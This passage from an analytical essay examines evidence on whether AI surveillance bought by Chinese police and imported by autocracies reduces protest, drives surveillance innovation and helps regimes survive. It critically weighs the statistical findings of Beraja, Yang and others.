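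It is harder to establish why autocracies buy from China. Chinese products may suit their needs or cost less. The Chinese government may also subsidize the sales as foreign policy, a possibility the researchers could not test. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have restricted their own sales, but China's exports already tilted toward autocracies before the first of these bans in 2018, though somewhat less. Chinese aid does not explain the tilt either. In the 2023 draft, countries with little AI investment of their own bought more from China, so part of the demand may come from governments that have no domestic supplier.

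The data have limits too. AI has no customs code, so the researchers counted announced deals for AI and used official trade statistics for everything else. Companies may not announce some deals, and American companies have more reason to stay silent when the customer is an autocracy, but the results for China were similar when the researchers excluded the United States. They know the value of only about 5 percent of the deals, so they cannot say which countries spend the most. Some buyers are private companies, although the results are similar for "smart city" deals alone.

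The closest parallel to the Chinese police contracts is in countries' imports during years of unrest. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rises by one standard deviation, the chance that it imports surveillance AI from China in the same year rises by 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers found no such rise in strong democracies, in imports of American surveillance AI, or in imports of other Chinese frontier technologies. This is the best available evidence that governments with few democratic constraints want the technology for political control. The estimate is less precise than the Chinese result, with a margin of error nearly as large as the effect, and yearly data cannot show whether the purchase came before or after the unrest.

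## Does AI surveillance keep autocracies in power?

Police may buy AI after unrest and still get little benefit from it. If the technology does work, it could reduce the number of protests in a city, help a regime last longer, or make the regime almost impossible to remove. There is reasonable evidence that it reduces protests and weak evidence that it helps regimes last longer, but the claim that it could make them almost impossible to remove rests only on argument.

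Writers often conflate these claims, and the name "AI-tocracy" encourages this. It refers to a cycle in which AI strengthens an autocracy and the autocracy's purchases stimulate more AI innovation. Beraja and colleagues write that AI "entrenches the regime", but they measured unrest and software releases in one country, where the same party ruled throughout. With no regime failure for comparison, they could not test whether AI helps a regime survive. They also say in a footnote that they do not attribute China's political stability primarily to AI ("yet"), and that AI is only one component of the state's coercive capacity.

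### Does police AI reduce protests?

Comparing later unrest in prefectures that bought more AI with unrest in those that bought less would be a misleading test of whether AI reduces unrest. Police buy AI where there has been unrest, and unrest tends to continue from one quarter to the next (the correlation is about 0.30). Prefectures with the most AI would therefore look troubled even if the AI worked well.

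Beraja and colleagues therefore asked how strongly different prefectures react to the same push toward unrest. They reused their weather-based predictions of unrest, which they call "conducive weather", and checked whether such weather leads to less unrest where the police already hold more AI:

unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × conducive weather + β₃ × (conducive weather × AI stock) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

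The AI stock is the AI that the prefecture's police had bought up to the previous quarter. β₂ is the effect of the weather where that stock is average, and β₃ is how much that effect changes with each additional standard deviation of the stock.

In the first version of the test, β₂ is 0.9176 and β₃ is −0.2265. With an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest than usual raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raises unrest by only 0.69 standard deviations, so the additional AI removes about a quarter of the weather's effect.

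That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.1153 and a 95 percent range from almost no reduction to about half. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, as is the estimate that controls for government revenue. The estimates that control for population, or include all the controls together, are significant at the 5 percent level.

The reduction of a quarter also applies to the weather's effect on unrest, not to total unrest. In a calendar quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more AI goes with only about 0.15 fewer unrest events, or 6 percent of the average of 2.4. When the weather is one standard deviation more conducive to unrest, it goes with about 4.3 fewer. Because the equation is linear, it implies that AI increases unrest when the weather discourages protest. The researchers note that this increase is not statistically significant, and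 it may be a by-product of fitting a straight line. If so, AI reduces unrest overall. If the increase is real, it largely cancels out the decreases, leaving an overall reduction close to 6 percent.

#### Is it the AI?

Although the weather is largely a matter of chance, the AI stock is not, and prefectures that buy more police AI may differ in other ways that make them calmer, such as having better-run governments or more ambitious officials. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the test with AI bought by agencies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools. If well-run governments were the explanation, this AI should appear to reduce unrest too. The estimate was −0.0441, about a fifth of the size of the estimate for police AI, and not statistically significant.

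This makes good government a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The two estimates differ by 0.18. If we treat them as independent, which is only roughly right, the standard error of that difference is about 0.12, too large to be confident that police AI has a different effect from other AI.

Other checks support the researchers' explanation. Neither past unrest nor local leaders' promotion prospects changed the effect of the weather. Police hiring fell after AI purchases, which could also have affected unrest, but controlling for past hiring left the estimate almost unchanged at −0.2718, significant at the 5 percent level.

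The result is stronger when police have bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. The researchers report that a one-standard-deviation increase in this combined stock halves the effect of conducive weather, although the coefficients in their table imply a 62 percent cut. Cameras alone had no such effect, possibly because someone still has to watch the footage when there is no software to analyze it.

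However, the combined test replaces the AI stock with the product of AI and cameras and doesn't also include the two as separate terms, so it can't show how much the cameras add. Prefectures with more of both also have more unrest in average weather, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, most likely because troubled places buy more equipment. The weather test was meant to avoid this problem.

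#### Fewer protests or fewer reports?

"It suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest," Beraja told Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. Police could use it to find organizers, follow suspects or frighten people who no longer expect to be anonymous in a crowd. The study cannot distinguish between these uses. Because it counts events in news reports, it also cannot show whether protests became smaller. If the police who buy AI also become better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest will fall by more than actual unrest. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, as they were for purchases, so underreporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

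Censorship can greatly reduce the number of protests that researchers record. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026), from Freedom House, a US organization that tracks political rights, recorded 846 protests in China between April and June 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February, and estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half. Before the campaign, it had already found that two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests had been deleted.

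Protest was still common in China after years of AI purchases. Tibetan Review, citing an analysis for Sky News, reported that the monitor's count of protests for the first 11 months of 2025 was 48 percent higher than in the same period of 2024. Police AI may have prevented some protests, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it, but any effect has been too small to make protest rare.

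### Does buying AI for control produce better AI?

The other half of the cycle runs from police contracts to innovation. The researchers call a contract "politically motivated" if a public security agency signed it in a prefecture where unrest in the previous quarter was above the median. As before, they infer the motive from timing. Since most prefectures have little unrest, "above the median" may sometimes mean only an event or two.

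Within two years of its first such contract, a facial-recognition company had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers and three or four for governments. Companies that won contracts had not been growing faster than others beforehand, which makes it less likely that the police simply picked companies that were already growing quickly.

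The police may also give companies something that other public customers do not, such as surveillance video for training their software. To test this, Beraja and colleagues compared companies that had police contracts with companies that had contracts from other agencies in equally restive prefectures. Those with police contracts released 9.8 more products. With controls for company size and contract value, the difference fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant when the researchers used unrest predicted from the weather to define restive prefectures. They consider the control for contract value too strict, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. Part of the advantage may therefore come from larger contracts rather than from police data.

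Companies whose first contract came from the police were also about three times as likely to start exporting, a difference of 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Yet only about 1 percent of the companies with politically motivated contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The difference can exceed that 1 percent because the analysis gives more weight to companies with more subsidiaries, so a few large groups may account for much of the result.

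The evidence that the whole industry benefits is less convincing. Companies that never won a contract but were headquartered where unrest occurred released about 24 more products over the next two years. The researchers see this as a possible sign that benefits spread between companies. But the increase is more than twice as large as it was for companies that won contracts. A more likely explanation is that unrest occurs more often in cities whose technology companies are growing anyway. When the researchers looked instead at companies based near a contract winner, they found almost no effect.

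Police contracts signed after little unrest also stimulated commercial software development, and the effect was at most somewhat larger after more unrest. Innovation may therefore depend on police purchases, whatever the reason for them. That weakens the claim that repression itself drives innovation, though it makes little practical difference if the police are large customers anyway.

Neither half shows that the cycle keeps going. The study counts new products but does not test whether they control unrest better than the old ones. If AI reduces unrest, police have one less reason to buy it, so the cycle continues only if governments keep buying it to prevent future unrest.

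### Do countries that import surveillance AI stay autocratic?

Other countries provide some evidence on survival, because their political systems did change. In their trade study, Beraja and colleagues compared election quality in 46 autocracies and weak democracies in 2005–2007 and around 2020. The index they used covers whether the opposition can run, whether the media are biased, whether voting is peaceful and whether monitors are present.

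Elections got worse in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in these imports was associated with a fall of 0.56 points in the index, nearly one standard deviation (about 0.6) among such countries. The result held when the researchers controlled for total AI imports, unrest, trade and the size of the economy. They found no similar decline in mature democracies.

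In the Taipei Times (2024), the researchers call the imports and the decline a "joint outcome" of a regime's pursuit of greater control, and they do not claim that the imports caused the decline. A government that has decided to hold on to power may buy surveillance AI, harass the opposition and restrict the press as parts of the same plan. Arms imports from China follow a similar pattern in years of unrest, which supports this reading. The timing also supports it, because the imports took place during the same period as the decline and some may have come after it began. In another version of the test, elections also got worse in the two years after the imports, but a government that was already tightening control would produce that pattern too.

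The estimate for American surveillance AI is similar, a fall of 0.67 points, but much less certain. If the association is real, it may have more to do with the governments that buy the technology than with Chinese products in particular. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter likewise found that the effect of technology transfers from the Chinese company Huawei on digital repression depended on the recipient's existing political institutions. They used comparable countries to estimate what would have happened without the transfers. A University of Chicago thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), argues that existing research substantially overstates how much China exports digital repression.

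The closest thing to a test of survival is a count of later transitions to democracy. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during high unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. If imports made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five (Fisher's exact test). The researchers call the result suggestive and acknowledge the small sample. The count also doesn't capture cases where one autocracy replaces another, so it is weak evidence of how long a particular regime lasts.

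### Could AI make autocratic rule permanent?

David Yang, one of the four economists behind these studies, considers the longer term in *China: Autocracy 2.0* (2024). Yang starts from two problems that every autocracy faces. Rulers cannot make believable promises, because nobody can stop them from breaking their word, and they lack reliable information, because people are afraid to tell them the truth.

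"Autocracy 1.0", such as China before the late 1970s, relies on fear and accepts knowing little about its people. "Autocracy 2.0", which China gradually became between the 1980s and the early 2010s, gives people reasons to want the regime to last, such as rising incomes, home ownership and careers for officials who deliver growth. It also tolerates some protests and online criticism, because the leadership learns from them where the trouble is.

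Yang leaves "Autocracy 3.0" open. It could bring a real transfer of power to the public, or a return to rule by fear with much better technology. Yang thinks recent trends point toward fear. Growth has slowed while people's expectations remain high, the government has cracked down on private companies, and an anti-corruption campaign has disrupted the careers of more than 4.7 million officials. (*AI-tocracy* uses the same label more narrowly, for a state that uses AI to monitor and predict behavior and to reward or punish people individually.)

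Technology could make this return last because it lowers the cost of coercion. A ruler who needs fewer people to watch the population has less reason to offer it prosperity in exchange for obedience. Yang adds the economist Jean Tirole's idea that a government could use a universal scoring system and social stigma to make people enforce its aims on one another. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), an MIT economist argues that as surveillance relies less on costly police forces, autocracies may even look less violent, because they can discourage unrest before it starts.

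The other argument is that autocracies can sustain the supply of surveillance technology. Entrepreneurs usually innovate less under autocracy because they fear that the state will seize what they build. But a regime that needs surveillance companies to stay in power has good reason to leave them alone, so investment in surveillance can continue even if the rest of the economy suffers.

Both arguments give reasons to expect a more durable autocracy, but neither shows that it would be permanent. Yang thinks China could still take a different path, and Beraja and colleagues say the cycle is not inevitable, because fear of expropriation could outweigh the benefits of state demand.

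The saving in labor is also uncertain. A police force can hire fewer recruits without shrinking, and the main text of the published article doesn't give the size of the fall in hiring. Yang accepts that facial recognition doesn't fully replace people and cites Pei's account of how much labor Chinese surveillance still requires.

People are also hard to predict. Since 2024, Freedom House has recorded at least 28 cases in which one person's suffering or death brought hundreds of people out to protest, usually against the official response. In June 2026, a case of animal abuse set off a major protest in Chongqing. A system trained on past unrest would have had little basis for predicting that protest. But police can identify the people who join a protest without having predicted it, so unpredictability makes their control less complete but does not make surveillance useless.

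Fear would make prediction even harder. When people stop complaining in public, the government loses information that helps it find grievances early, and its software loses data to learn from. Cameras can replace some of this information because they record where people go whether or not they speak, but they reveal little about what people want.

Money is a more immediate limit, because the local governments that pay for most policing are under financial strain. AI might save them labor, and facial recognition can identify protesters, but neither removes the causes of protest, such as employers being unable to pay their workers. Freedom House recorded 60 percent more protests over unpaid wages in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year than a year earlier.

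The strongest objection to the claim that AI surveillance can keep autocrats in power permanently is that people inside the regime can also overthrow them. An autocrat who promises to share power with allies, or money with the army, can break the promise once the danger has passed, and the allies know it. Yang treats this as a basic weakness of autocracy, and software that recognizes protesters doesn't make the promises more believable. AI could help a leader watch officials for signs of disloyalty, but someone has to run that system. Wang found that promoted police chiefs in China had already gained bargaining power within the government, and an official who controlled the surveillance of the leader's other rivals would have much more.
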